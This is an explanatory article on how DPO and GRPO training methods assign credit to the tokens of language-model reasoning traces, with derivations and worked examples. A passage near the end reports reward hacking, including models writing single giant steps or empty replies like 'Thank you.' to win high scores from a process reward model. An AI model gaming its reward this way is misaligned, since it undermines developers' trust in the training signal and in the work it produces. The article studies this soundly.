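# How DPO and GRPO assign credit across a reasoning trace

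## Reasoning traces, outcome rewards and the meaning of credit

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are two methods for further training a large language model that has already learned to predict text. Both adjust the model to make good responses more probable and bad ones less probable. Developers use them, among other things, to improve reasoning, such as how a model works through a mathematics problem in written steps before it answers. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes after the question, including its final answer. A step is a part of the trace, such as a line or a sentence, that contains one move in the reasoning.

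The training signal usually depends only on the final answer. A program compares that answer with a known solution and returns 1 or 0, which is the only feedback used in training. The trace leading to the answer can be long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives lengths of about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) for grade-school problems and about 23,000 on average for the model DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Some of those tokens advance the solution, many are filler, and a few may be mistakes that are corrected later in the trace. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each token contributed to the result.

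A common criticism of DPO and GRPO is that they do not try to assign credit across a reasoning trace. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) wrote in *VinePPO* that both methods give up fine-grained credit and treat every token alike. They found it puzzling that the methods often work well anyway, since reinforcement learning researchers have long held that accurate credit matters. Judging the criticism requires a precise definition of correct credit.

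### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one and appends it to the text. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, treats this as a decision process. The state sₜ is the question plus everything written so far, the action aₜ is the next token, and the policy π, the rule that gives each possible action its probability, is the language model itself. In *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), the next state is the old text with the new token appended, so the only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy.

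Because of that last property, anyone can return to the middle of a trace by feeding the partial text back to the model, then have it finish the problem many times. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that such resets are rare in the usual reinforcement-learning environments. With language models, resets can be used to measure how promising a partial solution is, though this requires extra sampling.

An action can be larger than a token. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats each line of the solution as one action, while the original derivation of DPO treats the entire response as one. This choice matters because credit can't be divided among actions when there is only one.

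### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is one score for a whole trace, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. In the decision process, the last token receives this score and every earlier token receives 0. A process reward is a score for each step, and a process reward model (PRM) is a model or procedure that produces such scores. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task.

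There is less agreement on what a process reward should measure. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, one that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps positive, neutral or negative, and supervised their model only up to the first incorrect step. Setlur and colleagues argue that the score should measure progress instead of correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach a solution. They define progress as the change in the chance of a right final answer from before the step to after it.

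### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

Progress has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning. The value V(s) is the expected outcome reward if the policy continues from state s. With a reward of 1 or 0, it is just the probability that the trace ends in the right answer. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the policy has written a particular next token a. The advantage is the difference:

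A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A token's advantage is positive when the token raises the expected reward above what the policy would get on average from that point, and negative when the token lowers it. Writing a token only appends it to the text, and no reward arrives before the end, so the token's Q-value equals the value of the text up to and including that token. The advantage is therefore the value after the token minus the value before it. For the last token, the reward replaces the value after.

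Training tries to raise J(θ), the expected outcome reward of a policy with parameters θ. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change θ:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Policy gradient training samples traces from the current policy. For each token, it finds the change in the parameters that would make that token more probable in its context. It then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the token's advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

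The advantage is one of several weights that can be used in this formula. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six, including the Q-value and the total reward of the whole trace. With exact values, all six give the same gradient in expectation. They differ in variance, which is how far an estimate from a limited number of traces strays from the true gradient, and the advantage comes close to the lowest variance possible. The inclusion of the total reward will be important for the criticism of GRPO.

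A baseline is a number b(s) that one subtracts from the reward to reduce this noise. It leaves the expected update unchanged, and Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give essentially this short proof:

E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first line writes out the average over next tokens and uses the fact that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The second line uses the fact that the probabilities of all next tokens sum to 1 for any parameters. The proof holds only if b depends on the text so far and not on the next token.

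Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and a correct trace earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With raw rewards, correct traces raise the probability of their tokens and wrong traces have no effect. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 changes the weights to +0.5 and −0.5, so the model also learns from wrong traces, while the average update stays the same. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, names the value V(s) as the most common baseline. Nobody can compute the value exactly for a large model, so most implementations train a second neural network to predict it.

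### A trace of four steps

In this example, a model is asked to solve 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 and writes a four-step trace that ends in the right answer. The values given for these quantities are illustrative.

| Step | What the model writes | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | Multiply out the bracket, then collect terms. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Sign error | That gives 5 − 2x − 6 = 1. | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
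| 3. Error caught | No: −2 times −3 is +6, so 11 − 2x = 1. | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| 4. Answer | So 2x = 10 and x = 5. | 0.9 | 1 (the reward) | +0.1 |

The policy solves this problem half the time, and the set-up doesn't change that. The sign error cuts the chance of success to one in ten. The value just before the error can still be 0.5 because it averages over everything the policy might write next. If the policy makes the sign error one time in five, its other continuations must succeed 60% of the time for the average to be 0.5. Step 3 has the largest advantage because the correction was decisive and unlikely. If traces that never correct the error always fail, a value of 0.1 means that the policy corrects it only about one time in nine. Step 4 has a small positive advantage because the model could still have made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic.

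Adding up the advantages gives

(0.5 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.9) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. The advantages along a trace therefore add up to R − V(s₀), the reward minus the value at the start. A trace that began from the same question and failed would have advantages summing to −0.5. The same cancellation happens within a step, so the step's advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages.

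The intermediate values cancel even when the estimates of them are wrong. Suppose someone estimates the value after step 2 as 0.5 when it is really 0.1. Step 2 then appears harmless, step 3 appears to add only 0.4, and the total is still 0.5. The total is therefore easy to calculate, since it requires only the reward and an estimate of how often the policy solves the problem. Credit assignment here means finding how that total divides among the steps. A method that uses only the total and gives every token the same weight reinforces the sign error as strongly as the correction.

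Defining credit as the advantage is a contestable choice. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They find that researchers broadly agree on the informal idea of credit as the influence of an action on an outcome, but have no agreed mathematical definition. Their table of common measures lists nine, including the advantage. The advantage is the natural choice here because it is the quantity in the policy gradient.

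A step's advantage also depends on the policy, so the −0.4 for step 2 describes this model at this stage of its training. For a stronger model that always caught its own sign errors, the value would be the same before step 2, after it, and after step 3, so both advantages would be zero. Setlur and colleagues make this point about measuring progress with a very capable solver, which succeeds after good and bad steps alike, so its success rate doesn't distinguish them. More generally, Zhang writes that a statement about credit has to specify which alternative action serves as the comparison and which policy continues afterwards, because different choices define different quantities.

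Correctness labels measure something different again, namely whether the reasoning so far is free of errors. The rule of Uesato and colleagues marks step 1 correct and steps 2, 3 and 4 incorrect, including the step that raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. The procedure of Lightman and colleagues would stop supervision at step 2, so the correction would get no label. It is reasonable to want to know whether a trace contains an error, but correctness and advantage can differ when a flawed trace recovers. A claim that a method "rewards bad steps" can therefore mean that it rewards steps labelled incorrect or that it rewards steps that lower the chance of success.

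In real traces, the chance of success tends to change at fewer steps than in this one. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated step advantages by sampling continuations on some of the MATH competition problems, and found that most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. In one of their example traces, the model always finished correctly after a single critical step. Finding the few steps that matter remains hard when the reward comes only at the end. *TPPO* (2026) still treats this as an open challenge, and notes that the more accurate estimates from sampling or tree search require extra computation during training.

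### Where DPO and GRPO came from

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict the preferences, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a change of variables removes the need for a separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. DPO instead trains the language model with a classification loss on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Their experiments covered sentiment, summarization and dialogue. To apply the method to mathematics, developers can check the final answers and mark a trace with the right answer as chosen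 and one with a wrong answer as rejected.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics as a modification of PPO. GRPO removes PPO's value network because that network is typically about as large as the language model and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. Instead, GRPO samples a group of traces for each question, 64 in the paper's main run, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Training with GRPO raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, and DeepSeek later used the method to train DeepSeek-R1. Both DPO and GRPO discourage the model from straying too far from a reference policy, a frozen earlier version of itself.

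Standard DPO is offline, so it trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, while GRPO is on-policy and keeps drawing new groups of traces from the current model, or from one only a few updates old. Shao and colleagues tested this difference on a simpler method that trains only on traces with right answers. Traces from the initial model and the current model gave similar results early in training, but those from the current model gave clearly better results later.

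This difference also affects credit, because values change as the policy changes. In GRPO's groups, the sign error in step 2 appears about as often as the current model makes it, and disappears once the model stops making it. With a fixed set of pairs, the same trace appears on every pass through the data, even when the values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 no longer describe the model being trained.

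## How GRPO weights the tokens of a trace

GRPO turns each trace's score, relative to the other traces in its group, into a weight for the trace's tokens.

### One weight per trace

Each round of training takes a question and samples a group of G traces from the current model. A checking program or a reward model gives each trace i a score rᵢ. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean:

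Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Shao and colleagues call this number the advantage and give it to every token in the trace. The hat marks it as an estimate. The exact advantage A(sₜ, aₜ) has an index t for the position in the text, but this estimate has none, so it is the same for every token. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO assigns credit between traces but not within them.

Suppose a group has eight traces and a right answer earns 1:

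| Right traces out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight on right traces | Weight on wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

The weights in a group always add up to zero. With two right traces and six wrong ones, each right trace therefore weighs three times as much as each wrong one. (These figures divide by G when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by G − 1, which makes the weights about 6% smaller here.)

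When all eight traces are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. Uniform groups are common for hard questions. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no right answer about 66% of the time, and a group of 64 about 4% of the time. Mishra and colleagues describe the result as a natural curriculum, in which the model learns from questions it solves only some of the time.

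The model in the running example solves 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 half the time, so the most likely result is four right traces out of eight. The trace with the sign error ends in the right answer, so its set-up, sign error, correction and last line all get a weight of +1. A correct set-up in a failed trace from the same group would get −1. The sign error also appears in failed traces, which push its probability down, so one trace doesn't determine what the model learns.

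The group mean isn't quite a proper baseline, because it includes the trace's own score and so depends on the tokens being weighted. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, without changing its direction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the mean of the other traces instead. If four of eight traces are correct, RLOO gives each correct trace 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, while subtracting the full group mean gives 0.5. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that the two versions differ only by this constant factor, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

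### What PPO's value network did

PPO's value network predicts V(sₜ) at every token, so the difference between two neighbouring predictions, δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), estimates the token's advantage. If the predictions were exact, PPO could give the sign error a negative weight even in a successful trace.

The predictions aren't exact, so PPO usually combines several differences through generalized advantage estimation:

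Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The formula leaves out a discount on later rewards, which training on reasoning traces usually doesn't need. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it trades bias against noise. At λ = 0 the estimate has little noise but includes all the errors of the value network. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving an unbiased but noisy estimate, R − V(sₜ), which is the reward minus the value before the token.

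The table below applies both settings to the running example. It treats each step as a single action and assumes an exact value network.

| Step | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO, mean subtracted | GRPO, also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2. Sign error | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3. Error caught | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4. Answer | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1 |

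A value network therefore doesn't guarantee that a bad step gets a negative weight. At λ = 1 the sign error gets +0.5, as it does in GRPO before the division. The network still helps at later steps. The last line gets little credit because success was already likely by then.

The value network's size and the difficulty of training it on a single final reward are two reasons to drop it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives another that applies to long traces. A model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial trace is less useful for predicting the final reward. In the running example, the network would have to estimate that a trace containing a plain mistake still has a one-in-ten chance of success.

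The report also compares the two algorithms on the MATH problems, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1. At 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives the last difference multiplied by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the final reward has almost no direct effect on early tokens, and their credit depends almost entirely on the network's predictions. PPO thus did best in the setting that relied least on the network to distinguish between steps. This fits DeepSeek's view that accurate token values are hard to learn, but it is one comparison on one model, and a better value network might have given a different result.

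### Clipping and the KL penalty

The full GRPO objective contains two further parts. Write Lᵢ for the number of tokens in trace i:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the trace. It starts at 1 and can change if training makes several updates on the same batch of traces. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two products, a token contributes no gradient once its ratio has passed the bound in the direction the weight moves it.

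Suppose one token causes the sign error, its probability starts at 0.2, and ε is 0.2. In a successful trace with a weight of +1, GRPO stops pushing the token's probability up once it passes 0.24. In a failed trace with a weight of −1, it stops pushing the probability down once it drops below 0.16. Clipping can therefore stop the push on some tokens in a trace while it continues on others, depending on how far each token's probability has already changed.

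Clipping matters less in some well-known runs than the formula suggests. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and the bounds never applied. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the report, Guo, Yang and colleagues give an ε of 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. The bounds on the ratio are then −9 and 11, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so only the upper bound can apply. Guo, Yang and colleagues found that a low ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while a high ε could make training unstable.

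The term Dᵢₜ is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. With x standing for the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current model, the estimate is

D = x − log x − 1

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. When every ρ is 1, the penalty changes the weight on a token from Âᵢ to Âᵢ + β(x − 1). Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. A token that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference policy has x = 0.5, which lowers its weight by 0.02. A token that has become four times less likely has x = 4, which raises its weight by 0.12.

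GRPO therefore doesn't update every token of a trace by exactly the same amount, even before clipping. But the KL term depends only on how far a token's probability has drifted from the reference policy, so it would treat the sign error and the correction alike if both had drifted equally. The term is also often tiny or absent. Guo and colleagues used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues left the term out, reasoning that it is meant to keep the model where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks answers is reliable everywhere.

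### Dividing by length and by spread

The factor 1/Lᵢ gives every trace the same total weight regardless of length, so each token in a longer trace gets less weight. In a group with four right answers, each token of a wrong 200-token trace gets a weight of −1/200, or −0.005, while each token of a wrong 2,000-token trace gets −0.0005, a tenth as much. Likewise, each token of a right 200-token trace gets ten times the reward of a token in a right 2,000-token trace.

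Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by length biases training towards short right answers and long wrong ones. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with questions from MATH and a reward of 1 or 0. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. When they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, length levelled off and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, while accuracy held up. Part of the growth in trace length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore come from GRPO's formula. The formula can't explain all of it, because length also rose with the reward without the divisions.

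*R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Between an early checkpoint and a later one, GRPO's wrong answers to grade-school problems grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. The measurement covers only 100 questions, and fewer wrong answers, so the difference could be noise. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that weighting by 1/L made training unstable for a base model whose traces for the same question varied widely in length, but not for a model that already wrote long traces of more even length.

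The bias also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues write PPO's objective without a division by length, but all five open-source implementations they checked included one. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves more weight than they would have in the plain policy gradient. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. When two of the eight answers in a group are right, the division raises the weight of a right trace from 0.75 to 1.73, a factor of 2.3. The factor is 2 when four answers are right and 3 when only one is.

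On very easy or very hard questions, traces with the rare outcome get larger advantages than traces on evenly split questions, but the average advantage across the group, ignoring sign, is smaller. It is 1 with four right traces out of eight, 0.87 with two and 0.66 with one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the averages would be 0.5, 0.375 and 0.22, so the division narrows the relative gap but doesn't reverse it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true only of the rare outcome.

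### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

Three methods from 2025 change these parts of the formula. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), by Liu and colleagues, removes the division by the standard deviation and replaces the trace length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write.

*DAPO* (2025), short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, keeps the standard deviation but averages over all the tokens in the group together. It also drops the KL penalty and adjusts the reward for very long traces. Two further changes affect which traces and tokens the model learns from. First, DAPO excludes groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that this takes extra computation. Second, DAPO sets the upper clipping bound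 further from 1 than the lower one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that this is meant to let unlikely tokens become more probable, so that the model keeps exploring.

The upper bound matters for rare steps like the correction in the running example, where the model catches its sign error only about one time in nine. If catching it depends on one token with a probability of 0.11, an upper bound of 1.2 lets that probability rise to about 0.13 before the update stops raising it. An upper bound of 1.28 would let it rise to about 0.14. The looser bound also applies to the token that makes the error, so it doesn't favour the correction over the mistake.

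Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, changes the probability ratio. GRPO computes a ratio for each token, while GSPO computes one for the whole trace and takes its Lᵢ-th root:

sᵢ = ( π(trace i, now) / π(trace i, when sampled) )^(1/Lᵢ)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of a trace's token ratios and clips or keeps the trace as a whole, whereas GRPO clips tokens one by one. The aim is to stabilize training, because single-token ratios are noisy and a long trace contains thousands of them. The change also makes credit more uniform across the trace by removing the differences between tokens that GRPO's separate ratios and clipping produce.

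The next table compares all four methods on one group, with four traces of 200 tokens and four of 2,000. Half the answers are right, every ratio is 1, there is no KL penalty, and Dr. GRPO's constant is 2,000. The table gives the weight on each token of a right trace in thousandths, omitting the common factor 1/G. The overall size of a row matters little because the learning rate can compensate for it, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns within each row.

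| Method | How it sets the weight of a token | Trace of 200 tokens | Trace of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Âᵢ divided by the trace's own length | 5 | 0.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | Score minus mean, divided by a constant | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DAPO | Âᵢ divided by the group's average length | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GSPO | Âᵢ divided by the trace's own length, through the root | 5 | 0.5 |

Dr. GRPO and DAPO make tokens count equally across traces, so a long trace influences the update more than a short one. In GSPO, as in GRPO, a token's weight depends on the length of its trace. Under these conditions, all four methods give every token in a trace the same weight, so the sign error gets the same positive weight as the correction.

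### The process-supervised version of GRPO

The paper that introduced GRPO also described a version with a score for each step. In this version, a process reward model scores the end of every step in every trace of the group. Shao and colleagues subtract the mean of all these step scores and divide by their standard deviation. The weight on a token is then the sum of the normalized scores from the step it belongs to onwards:

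Âᵢₜ = Σⱼ r̃ᵢⱼ, summed over the steps j that end at or after token t

Here r̃ᵢⱼ is the normalized score of step j in trace i. For illustration, suppose the four steps of the running example have normalized scores of +0.5, −1.5, +0.5 and +1. Each step's weight is the sum of its own score and all later ones, which gives the set-up +0.5, the sign error 0, the correction +1.5 and the last line +1. The steps get different weights, but the sign error's weight isn't negative because the positive scores after it cancel its own negative one.

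The sum also makes the weights depend on the number of steps. If every step in a trace scores slightly above average, the first step's weight includes the scores of all later steps, so it is larger in a longer trace. Changes in value along a trace don't cause this problem because they telescope, so their total never exceeds 1 when the reward is 1 or 0.

Shao and colleagues compared the two versions on two benchmarks, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their curves show that the version with step scores did better, and they take this as evidence for assigning credit more finely. But both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment shows only that the small model trained better when one learned model scored steps than when another scored whole traces. It doesn't show that step scores beat an exact check of the final answer, which is the reward that DeepSeek chose for its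 next reasoning model.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used outcome rewards

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, sampling 16 traces per question. The reward gave equal weight to getting the right answer and to putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags. A program checked each answer against the known solution or, for code, against a set of tests. Neither part of the reward measured the quality of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so a large gain was possible with uniform credit. Without a comparison run that used step-specific credit, the result doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same accuracy sooner, or a higher accuracy, with such credit.

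Guo and colleagues say they avoided neural reward models for reasoning, whether these scored outcomes or steps, because such models are open to reward hacking in long training runs, where the trained model finds text that scores well without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take computing power and complicate the procedure. DeepSeek's experience with general tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, supports the concern. It used learned reward models for those tasks, but limited the preference-based ones to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use led to hacking.

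In a section on unsuccessful attempts, *DeepSeek-R1* makes three objections to PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labelling may not be good enough, and labelling by people doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it adds cost.

According to the report, PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but their benefit in large-scale training was small relative to the computation they added. The report gives no figures for these trials and states that the failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

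*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) agrees that labels for every step cost far more than labels for outcomes, and that PRMs are easier to exploit, for instance with wordy steps that have no content. Even careful human labels are unreliable. Shao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset are wrong.

*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking. In one, the baseline penalized responses with more steps, and the model ended up writing its whole solution as a single very long step. In another, the model learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, which the PRM scored highly. The PRM scored each step from the text before it, so the scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. The paper's remedy was to add a reward for verifiably correct answers. This suggests that "inevitably"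 is too strong when a PRM supplements an answer check instead of replacing it.

The objections also don't all apply to every kind of step-specific credit. Only the first is about steps themselves; the second is about labeling steps as correct, and the third is about learned scorers. A method that estimates a step's value by sampling continuations and checking their final answers needs neither step labels nor a learned scorer, though the sampling takes extra compute.

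### Practice in 2026

Uniform credit was still in use at the start of 2026. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the January report on an open multimodal model for businesses, describes reinforcement learning with a modified DAPO. The developers kept DAPO's averaging over tokens, its wider upper clipping bound and its removal of the KL penalty. They filtered groups with uniform rewards more efficiently and added protection against very large probability ratios.

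The 80/20 rule, a 2025 technique, updates the model using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when choosing each token. The weighting is no longer uniform across the trace, since most tokens get no weight. But the selected tokens are those where the model was undecided, which aren't necessarily those that helped. They could include both the sign error and its correction, and in a successful trace both would get the same positive weight.

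Methods with uniform credit were still common starting points for research and teaching later in the year. *Learning from Hard Prompts*, from August, builds on DAPO and adjusts weights according to the difficulty of the question. *What Broke & Why*, from November, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the standard fixes for GRPO. But these publications and one company's report are not enough to establish whether uniform credit is still the usual choice for the largest models.

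## How DPO weights the tokens of a pair of traces

DPO also gives every token of a trace the same weight, but it sets that weight by comparing two traces instead of using the scores of a group.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. For a given question, π(y) is the probability that the policy writes trace y, and r(y) is the reward for that trace. Training should raise the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

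maximize E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The setting β controls the size of the penalty. Since the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over traces from π, the two terms combine into one:

−β E[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The inner denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all possible traces. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a proper policy:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

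The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

Suppose the reference policy solves 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 half the time, and the reward is 1 for a right trace and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 1, the best policy raises the probability of each right trace relative to each wrong one by a factor of e, about 2.7, and succeeds 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the success rate is above 99.99%. The factor is the same for all right traces, so a trace that makes the sign error and corrects it gains as much as one with no error.

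Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible trace. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ traces of just 100 tokens. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

It then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one trace to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With y⁺ for the chosen trace and y⁻ for the rejected one,

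P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Both traces answer the same question, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels in the difference. Only the probabilities of the two traces remain. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of π_opt and looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(m), with m = β [ log( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ]

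A trace's implicit reward is its log-ratio multiplied by β, and m is the margin between the two implicit rewards. The reference policy never changes, so its probabilities for the whole dataset need to be computed only once. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes computing them before the first update, which avoids keeping a second model in memory.

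The Bradley–Terry model suits human judges better than programs that check answers. If the right trace has a reward of 1 and the wrong trace a reward of 0, the model predicts that the right trace wins 73% of the time, but the program picks it every time. No finite margin between the rewards makes the predicted probability 100%, so the loss on checked pairs keeps falling as the margin grows, and developers have to decide when to stop training.

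### One weight for the whole pair

The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), so the update that lowers the loss on one pair is proportional to

β σ(−m) [ Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁺ₜ) − Σₜ ∇ log π(y⁻ₜ) ]

Here π(y⁺ₜ) is the probability of token t of the chosen trace, given the question and the text before it. The sums appear because the log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every token of the chosen trace gets the weight +βσ(−m), and every token of the rejected trace gets −βσ(−m). *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) also interprets each token's log-ratio as a reward for that token, but this doesn't change the update.

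The table gives the weights for one pair at β = 0.1.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin m | σ(−m) | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | ±0.05 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | ±0.043 |
| +20 | −10 | 3 | 0.047 | ±0.005 |
| −10 | −40 | 3 | 0.047 | ±0.005 |
| −2 | +1 | −0.3 | 0.57 | ±0.057 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference policy. In the second row, the chosen trace is about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start and the rejected trace about 0.37 times as probable, but the weight has dropped only slightly. By the third row, the model separates the pair clearly, and the pair has little further effect on training. The fourth row has the same margin, although both traces have become less probable. This can happen in practice because the loss depends only on the difference. In the last row, the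 model has shifted toward the rejected trace relative to the chosen one, and the weight is larger than at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the factor σ(−m) could make the model degenerate.

DPO always gives its two traces equal and opposite weights per token, whether the question is easy or hard, while GRPO's weights depend on how many traces in the group succeeded. DPO also doesn't divide by length, so at the start of training a chosen trace of 200 tokens has a total weight of +10 and a rejected trace of 2,000 tokens has a total of −100. In GRPO, the totals for all the traces in a group add up to zero.

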